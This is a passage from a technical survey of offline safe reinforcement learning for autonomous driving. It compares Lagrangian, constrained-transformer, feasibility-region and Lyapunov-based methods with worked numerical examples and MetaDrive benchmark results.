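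The Lagrange multiplier, which weights the safety penalty, rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is below it. The step size η sets how fast the multiplier changes.

In the first slow-car example, overtaking gained 2.42 in reward and raised the crash risk from 0.00001 to 0.001, so it pays as long as λ is below about 2,444. Let the limit be 0.0001 crashes per encounter, and start with λ at 2,000 and η at 1,000,000 (large because the costs are tiny). The policy overtakes every time, so

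new λ = 2,000 + 1,000,000 × (0.001 − 0.0001) = 2,900

At that value of λ, the policy follows every time. Its cost is below the limit, so λ drops by 90 per update. After six updates λ reaches 2,360, the policy overtakes again, and λ jumps to 3,260. From then on, there are ten rounds of following between rounds of overtaking, which matches the one-in-eleven mixture that was optimal for this limit. But no single policy in the sequence produces that mixture. If training stops on a round of overtaking, the saved policy has ten times the permitted risk. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* updates its multipliers with a controller that also accounts for how long the policy has exceeded the limit and how fast its cost is changing, which dampens these swings.

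This calculation used the true crash rates. Suppose the log contains few overtakes and the cost critic estimates their crash risk at 0.00005. This is below the limit, so λ falls by 50 per update and reaches zero after 40 updates. The policy then overtakes at every opportunity, at ten times the permitted risk, and nothing in the log will raise λ again. If the critic instead estimates the risk of following at 0.0002, both actions appear to exceed the limit, so λ keeps rising and the reward eventually has almost no effect on the policy.

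The benchmark's driving results show both kinds of failure. Reward is scaled so that 0 is the lowest recorded return on a task and 1 is the highest. Cost is given as a multiple of the limit, so any value above 1 breaks it. BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag add the same Lagrange multiplier to BCQ and BEAR, two methods that stay close to the recorded drivers. Averaged over three MetaDrive tasks, BCQ-Lag earned a reward of 0.51 but slightly exceeded the limit, with a cost of 1.01, while BEAR-Lag kept its cost to 0.30 but earned a reward of only 0.01. The benchmark's designers attribute this inconsistency to the difficulty of estimating a policy's cost offline.

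Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2022) designed constraints-penalised Q-learning (CPQ) to deal with underestimated costs directly. CPQ raises the cost critic's estimates for actions unlike the recorded ones so that they count as unsafe, and it ignores the reward value of unsafe actions. In the example of the broken-down lorry, nobody in the log swerved, and the reward critic wrongly gave swerving a value of 9. Suppose the cost limit is 0.01 and the cost critic also wrongly gives swerving a cost of 0.001. An ordinary multiplier would allow the swerve. CPQ raises the cost estimate above the limit and therefore ignores the reward value of 9.

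CPQ is therefore a counterpart to CQL, and like CQL it would rule out the swerve even if the hard shoulder were empty. In MetaDrive, CPQ stayed well within the safety cost limit, but its reward was −0.06, lower than that of the worst recorded drive. It isn't reliably cautious either, since its safety cost in two simulated robot tasks was about 10 and 12.5 times the limit.

### Asking for a reward and a cost

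Liu and colleagues introduced the constrained decision transformer (CDT), which works like the decision transformer described earlier, but its input also includes the cost that the recorded driver went on to incur. It does not use a cost critic. After training, an engineer sets targets for both reward and cost, such as 80 and 10. If the first step yields a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, the targets for the next step become 79 and 9.

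One trained network can work with many cost limits, whereas a multiplier method has to be retrained for each. But the two targets may conflict. If no recorded driver achieved a reward of 80 at a cost of 10, the network may reach 80 and exceed the cost limit, or stay within the limit and get a lower reward, and its training doesn't indicate which will happen.

Liu and colleagues resolve this by adding relabelled drives to the training data. Suppose that, among recorded drives with a cost of 10 or less, the best had a reward of 60 and a cost of 8. They copy that drive and leave its actions unchanged, but add 20 to the remaining reward and 2 to the remaining cost at every step, so the copy is labelled with a total reward of 80 and a total cost of 10. When the network is later asked for a reward of 80 at a cost of 10, which no recorded drive achieved, it will tend to imitate the best safe drive.

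On five robot tasks with a cost limit of 10, none of which involved traffic, CDT's average cost was 0.72 times the limit. It rose to 1.54 times the limit without the relabelled data, and to 4.55 times when CDT predicted a single action instead of a distribution over actions. A plain decision transformer with a cost target averaged 4.42 times the limit.

In traffic, a policy trained offline can again learn to copy lucky drivers. Liu and colleagues recognise that some recordings combine a high reward with a low cost by chance, and they filter out unusual ones. But lucky drives can also be common. In the earlier merging example, 90% of drivers who merged in front of another car did so without crashing, and those drives are far too common for an outlier filter to remove.

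### Treating the limit as a ceiling

Su, Peng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* that CDT treats a cost limit as a target, like reward, when it is a ceiling. A network given a target cost of 10 learns mostly from drivers whose cost was about 10, although a driver with a cost of 2 also met the limit and may well have driven better. The paper also argues that few recorded drives end up just below the limit.

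In a simplified MetaDrive task, the car earns more reward for going faster but incurs a cost above a speed of 10. A policy trained only on drives at exactly 10 kept overshooting the limit and correcting. A policy trained on all the slower drives as well settled at a speed safely below the limit.

B2R first removes every drive whose total cost exceeds the limit. It then adds each remaining drive's unused allowance to that drive's remaining cost at every step. For example, if the limit is 10 and a short drive's remaining cost at successive steps is 2, 2, 1 and 0, the unused allowance is 8 and the figures become 10, 10, 9 and 8. Every safe drive now starts at 10, so the network can use what it learned from all of them when the engineer asks for a cost of 10.

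The shift also changes what the cost figure means. In CDT's training data, it is the cost still to come, so it contains information about how the drive turned out. In B2R's, it is always the limit minus the cost so far, which can also be calculated on the road. The policy's safety therefore comes largely from removing costly drives, while the reward target steers it towards the better drives among those left. When Su and colleagues left out either the removal or the shift, costs rose in most of the tasks they checked.

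Filtering drives by their outcome doesn't remove the effect of luck. Of the drivers who merged in front, the filter discards the 10% who crashed, if the penalty for the crash was high enough, and keeps the 90% who took the same risk without crashing. A policy that copies the remaining drivers will still crash in about 10% of these merges. Good and bad luck should partly even out over a long drive with many small violations, but not when the violation is a rare crash.

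B2R comes with a proof that the chance of breaking the limit is at most

exp(−(δ − σH)² / (2 × H × C²))

where H is the number of steps, C the highest cost of one step, σ the average error in predicting cost, and δ a safety margin. For a drive of 1,000 steps with C = 1, no prediction error at all and a margin of 10, the bound is e^(−0.05) = 0.95. A guarantee that the car will break its limit no more than 95% of the time isn't worth much, so the case for B2R rests on its test results.

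*Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (2024) presents a related method, TraC, which sorts recorded drives into desirable and undesirable and trains the policy to favour the desirable ones. Su and colleagues consider this sorting too coarse because it does little to identify which actions within a drive led to its cost.

### States from which a crash is avoidable

Another weakness of limits on total cost is that a car may incur no cost until after a crash has become unavoidable. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards the broken-down lorry, can brake at up to 8 m/s², and has no room to swerve. It needs 25 metres to stop. From 30 metres away it can still avoid the crash, but from 20 metres it will hit the lorry at about 9 metres per second even under full braking. The car has incurred no cost in either position, but only the first is in the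 feasible region, the set of states from which some policy can avoid every future violation.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) used this distinction in FISOR, a method based on a feasibility-guided diffusion policy. In feasible states, FISOR seeks the highest reward it can get while keeping the car in feasible states. In infeasible states, it ignores the reward and tries to reduce the safety violation. Each recorded state therefore has one goal, and there is no weight between reward and safety to tune.

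*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* explains how to learn the feasible region from a log, following FISOR. Each state gets a hazard h(s) of −1 if it has no cost and 25 if it has any. A hazard critic, Q_h(s, a), then estimates the worst hazard the car will meet after action a, provided that it drives as safely as possible from then on. Its training target is

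(1 − γ) × h(s) + γ × max(h(s), V_h(s′))

where V_h(s′) stands for the hazard of the safest recorded option in the next state. With γ at 0.99, a step that leads straight into the lorry has a target of 0.01 × (−1) + 0.99 × 25 = 24.74. The step before that, if the crash is already unavoidable, has a target of 24.48. If the car can stop in time, the target is −1. A positive value marks an infeasible state, and an unavoidable crash keeps the value positive for 324 steps beforehand, which is half a minute at ten steps a second.

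The formula works well when each action has only one possible outcome, but in traffic an action can have several, and the critic learns an average over them. If an action leads to a collision with probability p and is otherwise harmless, its average target is 25.74p − 1, which is negative for any p below about 3.9%. The critic would therefore class an overtake as feasible whether its collision probability was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 50. In theory, the car can avoid every violation from a feasible state, but here "feasible" means only that the estimated risk is below a threshold that depends on the choice of 25.

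The method can also be too cautious. V_h should be the lowest hazard among the recorded actions, but the critic approximates it with a reversed form of the expectile regression used in implicit Q-learning. Suppose that in one state half the recorded drivers braked, with a hazard of −1, and half drove on and crashed, with a hazard of 25. At the published expectile setting of 0.9, V_h solves 0.1 × (25 − V_h) = 0.9 × (V_h + 1), which gives 1.6. The state therefore counts as infeasible, even though half the drivers avoided the crash. About three-quarters of them would have to brake for it to count as feasible.

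### From FISOR to FOCAL

In the same 2026 paper, Keswani, Bhattacharyya and two colleagues propose FOCAL, a successor to FISOR. FOCAL keeps the feasible region but changes how the policy learns from the critics.

FISOR copies recorded actions with exponential weights, much as implicit Q-learning does, so errors in the critic grow quickly. If the critic overrates an action by 2 and the weight is the exponential of its advantage, the action counts 7.4 times as much as it should. An error of 4 makes that 55 times. Real systems cap the weights, but then they can't tell apart the actions at the cap. FOCAL instead starts from the recorded action and moves it a little in the direction that the relevant critic prefers. In a feasible state, it minimises

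(recorded action − new action)² − λ_r × Q_r(new action)

where Q_r is the reward critic and λ_r sets the size of the move. If the recorded acceleration is 1.0 m/s², λ_r is 1, and the estimated reward rises by 0.4 for each extra m/s², the best new acceleration is 1.0 + 0.4 / 2 = 1.2 m/s². In an infeasible state, the hazard critic takes over and moves the action towards lower hazard.

FOCAL discards transitions where the two hazard estimates disagree, such as a harmless action in a state classed as infeasible. The team attributes these disagreements to network errors, but the braking example produces one without any. V_h is 1.6 and braking has a hazard of −1, so FOCAL would discard the data from drivers who braked and learn from those who crashed, nudging the crashed drivers' actions towards safety. Such disagreements made up less than 5% of the training data in the one robot task where the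 team counted them. Nobody seems to have counted them in driving data.

The policy is a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that turns a random code and the current state into an action resembling the recorded ones. While driving, FOCAL draws 16 codes and turns each into a candidate action. When the hazard critic estimates that the car is close to a violation, FOCAL draws the codes from a narrower range so that the candidates are more typical of the data. It then discards candidates with positive hazard and takes the remaining one with the highest estimated reward. If none remain, it takes the candidate with the lowest hazard.

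Narrowing the range clearly helped in one of four robot tasks, where cost fell to 0.80, compared with 1.36 to 1.63 with a fixed range. The hazard critic remains the weak point. In three other robot tasks, it had classed the chosen action as feasible in 12.5% to 25.7% of the examined steps that came before a violation. The paper reports no such figures for driving.

Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2025) also use an autoencoder in their latent safety-constrained policy (LSPC), but they build the safety limit into it. They first train the autoencoder to reproduce the safer recorded actions. A second stage then searches for high reward within a restricted range of the autoencoder's codes, which should still decode to fairly safe actions. However, the autoencoder has to learn the safety limit from the same imperfect cost estimates.

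### Which parts of the scene cause the cost

Any estimate of cost also depends on how the network represents the scene. Suppose most recorded crashes happened at busy junctions, mainly because the ego vehicle was going too fast. A network might learn to associate high cost with junctions and give little weight to speed. Its estimates would fit the log well but would be too low on a fast road that is empty except for one stopped lorry.

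Lin, Ding and colleagues (2024) try to prevent this with FUSION, an offline method for driving that learns a causal representation of the state. It models how the parts of the scene and the ego vehicle's action affect the next state, the reward and the cost, and it trains a sequence model broadly similar to CDT on that structure. It is meant for traffic that differs from the training data, where misleading correlations are most likely to stop holding. However, logs of human driving rarely contain the same scene with only one thing changed, so the causal links FUSION finds are partly assumptions. The comparisons below don't include FUSION.

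### Results on the MetaDrive tasks

The table shows results from Su and colleagues' comparison, averaged over the benchmark's nine MetaDrive tasks. Some of the comparison's figures come from the benchmark itself. Su and colleagues tested each method at three cost limits, with three training runs and 20 drives per run. COptiDICE, which reweights recorded transitions to fit a cost limit, is a constrained version of OptiDICE, which appeared in the earlier CARLA comparison.

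| Method | Reward | Cost (limit = 1) | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, all drives | 0.42 | 2.06 | 0 of 9 |
| Cloning, safe drives only | 0.18 | 0.58 | 8 of 9 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.54 | 2.05 | 1 of 9 |
| CPQ | −0.06 | 0.06 | 9 of 9 |
| COptiDICE | 0.58 | 2.77 | 0 of 9 |
| CDT | 0.42 | 0.80 | 7 of 9 |
| TraC | 0.35 | 0.05 | 9 of 9 |
| B2R | 0.72 | 0.62 | 9 of 9 |

B2R performed best, with the highest reward of any method and costs within the limit on every task. BCQ-Lag's multiplier appears to have achieved very little, since the method's cost is the same as that of copying every driver, good and bad. BCQ-Lag and COptiDICE earned extra reward, but their costs were two to three times the limit.

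The averages also hide some violations. CDT was within the limit overall, but its cost was 2.41 in dense traffic on medium roads, where its reward was also highest, at 0.88. Cloning only safe drives still led to a cost of 3.25 on hard roads with sparse traffic. Compounding error is a likely reason.

The FOCAL team ran its own comparison on the same nine tasks, using a single cost limit of 5 per drive, which is probably much stricter. The last column shows each cost converted back into units per drive.

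| Method | Reward | Cost (limit = 1) | Tasks within the limit | Cost units per drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, all drives | 0.40 | 3.21 | 0 of 9 | 16 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.59 | 7.48 | 0 of 9 | 37 |
| CPQ | −0.06 | 0.24 | 9 of 9 | 1.2 |
| COptiDICE | 0.63 | 10.26 | 0 of 9 | 51 |
| CDT | 0.25 | 1.45 | 4 of 9 | 7.2 |
| LSPC | 0.59 | 1.22 | 3 of 9 | 6.1 |
| FISOR | 0.36 | 0.25 | 9 of 9 | 1.2 |
| FOCAL | 0.35 | 0.70 | 9 of 9 | 3.5 |

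Only CPQ, FISOR and FOCAL stayed within the limit on every task, and CPQ again earned almost no reward. COptiDICE earned the highest reward but also exceeded the limit most. BCQ-Lag and LSPC had the next highest reward, both at 0.59, but BCQ-Lag's cost was about seven and a half times the limit, while LSPC's was only 1.22 times. In the three tasks where LSPC met the limit, it earned the highest reward of any method that met it. In one of those tasks, LSPC's average cost was 0.91, but its three training runs varied so much that at least one must have exceeded the limit.

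For driving, these figures give little reason to prefer FOCAL to FISOR. FISOR earned more reward in six of the nine tasks and had about a third of the safety cost. FOCAL did much better in two, both on medium roads. FOCAL's nine task scores average 0.36 rather than the published 0.35, so the two methods are level on average reward. FOCAL is faster, taking 1.4 seconds for 1,000 steps of a simulated walking robot where FISOR took about 18. But FISOR's 18 milliseconds a step would be quick enough for a car that makes ten decisions a second, if the car's computer matched the one in the laboratory.

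This second comparison omits B2R and TraC, although both are older than FOCAL. Su and colleagues say that B2R also struck a better balance than FISOR under FISOR's stricter limits. Those limits would be a harder test for B2R, because fewer drives pass its filter when the limit is lower. It is hard to say whether B2R or FOCAL is better for these tasks until someone compares them directly.

### What a limit of five allows

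If each unsafe event adds 1 to the total, a limit of 5 allows an average of five unsafe events per drive. By that count, FOCAL's policy, which is classed as safe, averages about 3.5 unsafe events, and FISOR's averages more than one. The total includes both speeding and collisions. If the simulator adds 1 for every unsafe time step, a second of speeding could add 10, while a crash that ends the drive could add only 1.

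If a crash ends the drive and has a cost of 1, a policy that never speeds or leaves the road but crashes once in every drive has a normalised cost of 1 / 5 = 0.2. It would pass the benchmark's safety test with a lower average cost than any method in the second table.

The limit also applies to an average over drives. A policy that incurs no cost on 19 drives and a cost of 90 on the twentieth averages 4.5, which is within the limit. Giving crashes a separate cost would help, and a designer could then limit them to one in 10,000 drives. That limit would still allow some crashes, and passengers couldn't use it to judge the risk of the particular drive they were on.

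Only a cost limit of zero forbids every crash, and offline data are poorly suited to training under that limit. In three of the benchmark's robot datasets, fewer than 3% of the recordings had zero cost, so the FOCAL team couldn't train on those alone. Human driving logs have the opposite problem, since they contain almost no crashes to learn from. Methods based on the feasible region aim for zero violations from the start, but their critics are also estimates, and their benchmark scores still depend on average cost. The FOCAL team says its method gives no guarantee for individual states during driving, so preventing a particular crash would require a separate check on each planned motion.

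## Adding exploration to an offline learner

In reinforcement learning, exploration usually means trying an unfamiliar action and observing what happens. An offline learner can't observe new outcomes, so when it considers actions that the recorded drivers didn't take, it has to choose among them using the critic's estimates.

BCQ adjusts actions typical of the log and picks the one with the highest estimated value, so allowing larger adjustments makes it explore. Suppose its generative model proposes braking at 6 m/s² in front of the broken-down lorry. Raising the adjustment limit from 0.5 to 3 m/s² widens the range BCQ can consider from 5.5–6.5 m/s² to 3–9 m/s². The wider range may contain a better action, but the critic's estimates become less reliable further from the recorded actions.

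Suppose one of ten candidates is truly better than the others by 1, and the critic's errors are independent and average zero. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, as they might near the data, the policy almost always picks the best candidate. If the standard deviation is 2, it picks the best candidate only about 20% of the time, compared with 10% for random choice.

This is the same extrapolation error that made Noguchi and Yamamoto's policy crash more often without a pull towards expert-like trajectories.

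### Noise in the weights

Shi and colleagues consider BCQ too conservative. They widen its search by adding noise to the weights of the perturbation network, the part that adjusts the proposed actions. The technique comes from Fortunato, Azar and colleagues (2017), in *Noisy Networks for Exploration*, who designed it for online learning. Each weight becomes

w = μ + σ × ε

Training sets μ and σ, while ε is a random number drawn from a fixed distribution with a mean of zero. (Shi and colleagues write that ε can be learned too, which is probably a slip, since it would then no longer be noise.)

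For example, a single weight with μ = 0.2, σ = 0.05 and an input of 2 adds 0.2 × 2 = 0.40 to the proposed acceleration when there is no noise. Drawing ε = 1.2 raises the weight to 0.26, which adds 0.52, and drawing ε = −1.2 lowers it to 0.14, which adds 0.28. A proposed acceleration of 1.0 m/s² therefore becomes 1.40 m/s² without noise, and 1.52 or 1.28 m/s² with these draws. A real network has many such weights, so each draw changes how it responds to every state.

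Fortunato and colleagues prefer adding noise to the network's weights over adding random jitter to each action, because one draw of the noise can change behaviour consistently over several steps. For example, a car might drive a little more boldly throughout an overtake instead of making small, random steering movements. Their method scored substantially higher than the usual exploration techniques on many of 57 Atari games, but the program was playing those games and seeing the results. In Shi and colleagues' method, the noise only produces new candidate actions for the critic to value.

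Training also affects how much noise remains. The perturbation network is trained to raise the critic's average value, so σ shrinks where noise lowers that average. This happens around a peak in the critic's estimates, where moving in either direction lowers the value. Noise remains or grows where the estimates curve upwards, because the possible gain on one side exceeds the loss on the other. An upward curve away from the data may reflect better actions or an extrapolation error, and σ grows in both cases.

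BCQ normally caps its adjustment to each candidate action at Φ, but this cap doesn't appear in Shi and colleagues' published algorithm. If their code kept the cap, the noise only spreads candidates within BCQ's existing range. Without it, nothing limits how far the candidates can move from the recorded actions.

### A quantity that must fall

Shi and colleagues try to offset the risk of a wider search with a Lyapunov function, V. V is zero at one target state and positive everywhere else, and it must fall along every path the system takes. If V keeps falling, the system settles at the target.

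Suppose a car is x metres from the centre of its lane, and let V = x². If the car moves towards the centre at 0.5x metres per second, V changes at a rate of 2x × (−0.5x) = −x². This rate is negative whenever the car is off-centre, so V shrinks and the car returns to the centre.

Shi and colleagues learn V together with a model of the dynamics, f, which predicts how fast each part of the state changes. They borrow the design from Manek and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models*. An ordinary network first makes a prediction, f̂, and a formula then corrects any prediction under which V wouldn't fall fast enough:

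f(s) = f̂(s) − ∇V(s) × max(0, ∇V(s) · f̂(s) + αV(s)) / |∇V(s)|²

Here ∇V is the slope of V, and α sets how fast V must fall. Suppose the car is 1 metre off-centre, the network predicts it will drift further out at 0.5 metres per second, and α = 1. V is 1 and its slope is 2, so the correction is 2 × (2 × 0.5 + 1) / 2² = 1. The corrected model predicts a velocity of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 metres per second, which is back towards the centre.

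The formula changes only the model's prediction of the car's motion. Manek and Kolter prove that such a model is stable everywhere, even with random weights before training, so its stability is no evidence that a real car is stable. They trained their models on observed motion, including that of simulated pendulums with friction, which come to rest, but a car skidding off the road might not.

### The highway and parking tests

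Shi and colleagues tested their method on two tasks in highway-env, an open-source driving simulator. In the highway task, the car has to drive as fast as possible without colliding, and overtake slower traffic when it can. In the parking task, it has to stop in a bay with the correct heading. The parking reward at each step is minus the squared difference between the car's state and the goal state, minus a further 5 if the car hits an obstacle.

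The data came from an online DDPG learner trained for 5,000 steps, far fewer than the 100,000 to one million that Fujimoto and colleagues used to test BCQ. Shi and colleagues trained each method for 200 episodes with a discount factor of 0.7, and evaluated it every ten episodes using five random seeds. They compared DDPG, BCQ, BCQ with noise ("Noisy BCQ") and their full method, which adds the Lyapunov term.

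The results appear in plots, without a table of values. The full method earned the highest returns on both tasks, and Noisy BCQ also beat plain BCQ on both. In the parking task, the noise led the car to use a much wider range of actions. Adding the Lyapunov term kept that range of actions but confined the car to a smaller range of states.

On the highway, Noisy BCQ often came within 5 metres of other vehicles, while the full method kept a much larger minimum distance. The full method also parked with smoother steering and gentler acceleration than Noisy BCQ, and had the highest success rate of the three BCQ variants.

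These results suggest that a wider choice of actions helps when the recorded driver drives poorly. After 5,000 steps, the DDPG learner had probably found few good actions, so a policy gained little by staying close to its driving. Competent human drivers leave less room for improvement, and the same noise could worsen a policy trained on their driving. Shi and colleagues plan to use real-world driving data in future work.

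The safety results are harder to interpret. The distance comparison leaves out plain BCQ, so the Lyapunov term may have removed only a danger that the noise introduced. Shi and colleagues also don't report collision rates, though a car can keep its distance on most drives and still crash on a few.

### Does the safety term reach the policy?

A more basic problem is that the Lyapunov term, as published, has no effect on the car's actions. The term is the average over recorded states of

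max(0, −V(s)) + max(0, rate of change of V under f) + V(0)²

The three parts penalise a negative V, a rising V, and a V that isn't zero at the target. Shi and colleagues add this average, L, to the critic's loss and adjust the weights of the critic, V and f together to minimise the sum.

The Lyapunov term L depends on V and f but not on the critic's weights, so its gradient with respect to those weights is zero and it does not change the critic's updates. The perturbation network trains only on the critic's estimates, and the policy uses those estimates to choose its action, so L affects neither of them.

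L also has almost nothing to penalize. The paper's formula for V makes it zero at the target and positive everywhere else, so the penalties for a negative V and for a non-zero V at the target are always zero. The correction to f makes V fall, which removes the remaining penalty except near the target. V can still rise there because Shi and colleagues replace the exact max(0, ·) used by Manek and Kolter with a smoothed version that corrects slightly too little.

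None of the published losses trains the dynamics model f to match the recorded motion, so f could predict anything that makes V decrease. The model also takes only the state as input, so it predicts the same motion whether the car brakes or swerves.

The car also can't reach the target in the parking task. V reaches its minimum when every number in the state is zero, but the state includes the cosine and sine of the car's heading, which are never both zero. Measuring the state relative to the parking bay would solve this, but the paper doesn't describe such a step. The highway task has no natural target.

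If the code followed the published equations exactly, the full method and Noisy BCQ would differ only by chance. The reported differences look too large and consistent to be chance, so the code may well depart from the equations. The paper certainly contains at least one misprint. It gives the critic loss as the plain difference between target and estimate, which training could reduce without limit by raising the estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues square this difference, and Shi and colleagues presumably did the same in their code.

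### Connecting the Lyapunov term to the action

Letting the critic and V share layers wouldn't fix the method, because L would still be almost zero. Subtracting a measure of risk from the critic's target could work if that measure depended on the action. The most direct fix is to include the policy's action in the dynamics model, train that model on recorded transitions, and penalise the policy when its action makes V rise.

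*Neural Lyapunov Control* (2020), which Shi and colleagues cite for their loss, trains the controller and V together in this way. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) does so with the penalty

max(0, V(f(s, π(s))) − V(s) + δ)

where π(s) is the policy's action, f now gives the next state, and δ is the smallest acceptable fall in V. Suppose the car is 1 metre off-centre, V is the squared offset, and δ is 0.05. An action that moves the car 0.1 metres further out raises V from 1 to 1.21, for a penalty of 0.26. Moving 0.1 metres inwards lowers V to 0.81, and the penalty is zero. The penalty now depends on the action, so training can steer the policy inwards.

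*Data-Driven Control with Inherent Lyapunov Stability* (2023) extends Manek and Kolter's correction to a model with a controller, and learns the model, the controller and the Lyapunov function V together. The corrected model is stable under that controller by construction, but whether the real car is stable still depends on how accurate the model is.

The model's accuracy is a particular problem offline, because it has to predict the results of actions missing from the log. Extrapolation error then occurs in the model instead of the critic, and the policy may prefer an action because the model wrongly predicts a safe return to the lane. *Stabilizing Neural Control Using Self-Learned Almost Lyapunov Critics* (2021) handles policy changes by collecting new trajectories after each update and relearning V from them. The paper describes its method as "inherently on-policy", and a fixed log can't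 supply those new trajectories.

### Stability does not prevent collisions

Even a working Lyapunov term would only bring the car to its target, and the path there can pass through an obstacle. Suppose a car is 10 metres from a parking bay, another car is parked halfway along the straight path to it, and V is the squared distance to the bay. If the first car drives straight ahead, V falls steadily from 100 to 25, so the Lyapunov condition holds right up to the collision.

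The same condition can also rule out a safe manoeuvre. A driver 4 metres from the bay may need to pull forward to 6 metres before reversing in, which raises V from 16 to 36. A differently shaped V might allow this, but someone would have to find it. Collision avoidance needs a boundary around dangerous states, which control barrier functions are designed to provide.

### Lyapunov conditions that restrict the policy

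Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, use a Lyapunov condition to limit a policy so that the system stays within its region of attraction, the set of states from which the current policy is sure to bring it back to the target. They suggest that a self-driving car's target could be driving at a reasonable speed in the middle of the lane.

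Their method predicts the next value of V, along with a margin of uncertainty. An action passes only if the highest plausible next value is below the current one by more than a set amount. This amount accounts for the gaps between the states that the method checks. Suppose V is now 4 and the set amount is 0.2, so the next value must be below 3.8. If the predicted value is 3.2 and the uncertainty is 0.5, V could be as high as 3.7, so the action passes. A less familiar action with the same prediction but an uncertainty of 0.7 could lead to 3.9, so it fails. BCQ's perturbation network has no such check on unfamiliar actions.

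To expand the safe region, the method tries the actions with the most uncertain outcomes among those it can show to be safe, and updates the model with the results. In a simulation, Berkenkamp and colleagues trained a policy to balance a pendulum upright. After 50 measurements, the region had grown considerably, and the pendulum never fell during training.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions:

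- the system is deterministic, and small changes in state or action never cause sudden jumps in behaviour;
- the model's margins of uncertainty contain the true behaviour with high probability;
- someone supplies a suitable V;
- the initial policy is already stable in some small region.

Traffic violates the first assumption, because other drivers can respond to the same manoeuvre in different ways. The checking also becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. At 100 values per variable, a pendulum's angle and speed give 10,000 combinations, but the six variables in the parking task would give a trillion. A fixed log could help certify only an initial region, because expanding that region requires new measurements.

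In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) instead use a Lyapunov function that is an upper bound on the policy's expected total future cost, so it doesn't need a target state. They start with a baseline policy that meets the cost limit and divide the unused part of the limit among the steps of a trip.

Suppose the limit is 0.01 expected collisions per trip, the baseline policy's expected cost is 0.004, and a trip has 100 steps on average. The unused 0.006 allows 0.00006 of added cost per step. If the baseline always follows a slow car and overtaking adds 0.00099 to the expected cost, the new policy can overtake with probability at most 0.00006 / 0.00099, or about 6%. Unlike Shi and colleagues' term, this rule directly changes how often the policy takes each action.

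The guarantee requires a baseline policy that is already within the limit, trips that end within a bounded time, and accurate estimates of cost. Chow and colleagues also assume that the baseline is close to the best policy in order to show that the permitted policies include the best one. Their limit applies to expected cost, so it allows some collisions.

Chow and colleagues tested their methods on a 25 × 25 grid, where a simulated robot had to reach a goal while keeping the number of obstacles it passed through within a limit. Their learning algorithms started from a random policy, and once they had found a policy within the limit, every later one stayed within it. A comparison method that used a Lagrange multiplier was more likely to break the limit during training. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) extends the approach to continuous actions, which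 steering would need.

The learning algorithms reuse stored transitions, so a researcher could try running them on a driving log. But if the cost critic underestimated the risk of an untried action, that action would again appear to be within the safety limit.

### Calculating scores for untried trajectories

Some driving research from 2025 and 2026 widens the choice of actions without relying on a critic's estimates. A program can score an untried trajectory by comparing it with the recorded positions of the road edges and other vehicles. In the lorry example, a program given the barrier's position would calculate that swerving ends in a collision and could score it zero, instead of the critic's 9.

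*Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) does this for a fixed set of trajectories meant to cover almost every way of driving. It scores the whole set in each recorded scene and trains the policy to raise its average score. Suppose braking for the lorry scores 0.9, while driving on and swerving both score zero. A policy that brakes 20% of the time averages 0.18, and training raises this by making braking more likely. The policy learns about all three options from one scene, whichever one the human driver chose.

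*Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the recorded driving. The method smoothly bends the human's trajectory into many alternatives, simulates the car following each one, and scores the results against the recorded traffic. The policy learns from the best and most varied alternatives, while a separate network learns to judge trajectory quality from all of them, including the poor ones. This is similar to BCQ's search around recorded actions, but it uses calculated scores instead of the critic's estimates.

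Both methods score trajectories against traffic that doesn't react, so they replace the critic's errors about untried actions with errors about other people's reactions.

The policy also won't necessarily use the extra candidates. *Devil is in Narrow Policy* (2026) studies driving models trained first by imitating humans and then by reinforcement learning. It finds that after imitation, a model may produce nearly identical trajectories for a scene. Many of these systems learn by comparing several sampled trajectories, and if all of them score 0.8, the comparison doesn't show what to change. The paper's remedy is to preserve more variety during imitation.

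*ExploreVLA* (2026) rewards the policy for producing novel trajectories. It scored 90.4 out of 100 on NAVSIM, a benchmark that combines collisions, staying on the road, progress and other measures, and 93.7 when counting only the best of several trajectories. *Devil is in Narrow Policy* reports a best-of-several score of 94.8 for its own method. The 3.3-point gap between *ExploreVLA*'s two scores suggests that its policy often produces a better trajectory than the one it would normally choose. A car would need a reliable way to recognise the better trajectory while driving, and a novelty reward can't provide that because trajectories that end in a crash can also be novel.

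*DriveZero* (2026) moves away from fixed recordings because each recorded scene contains only one of the futures that could have followed. It trains a policy by reinforcement learning in simulated traffic, then uses that policy's drives instead of human ones to teach a camera-based model. The simulator provides the outcomes of actions that were not tried in the log, as long as its drivers behave enough like real ones.

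## Exploring safely in simulators and on roads

A car that learns while driving can correct its critic by trying actions whose value the critic overestimates, but trying them may cause a collision. Safe exploration methods are designed to make the same corrections with fewer crashes, usually in a simulator.

A method that crashes less than another during training can still crash more afterwards. *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports both counts for a simulated car turning left across traffic. In the lighter of two traffic flows, SAC (soft actor-critic, a standard online learner) collided about 167 times in 1,000 training drives and had a final collision rate of 1%. The team's own method, GTR2L, collided 73 times during training but had a final rate of 2%.

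### Limiting each exploratory step

Many online learners explore by adding random variation to their actions. Optimistic exploration is more directed. It trains several critics to estimate the value of each action, takes an estimate near the top of their range, and shifts the action in the direction that raises this estimate fastest. The car therefore tries actions that might be very good, including some whose value is still uncertain.

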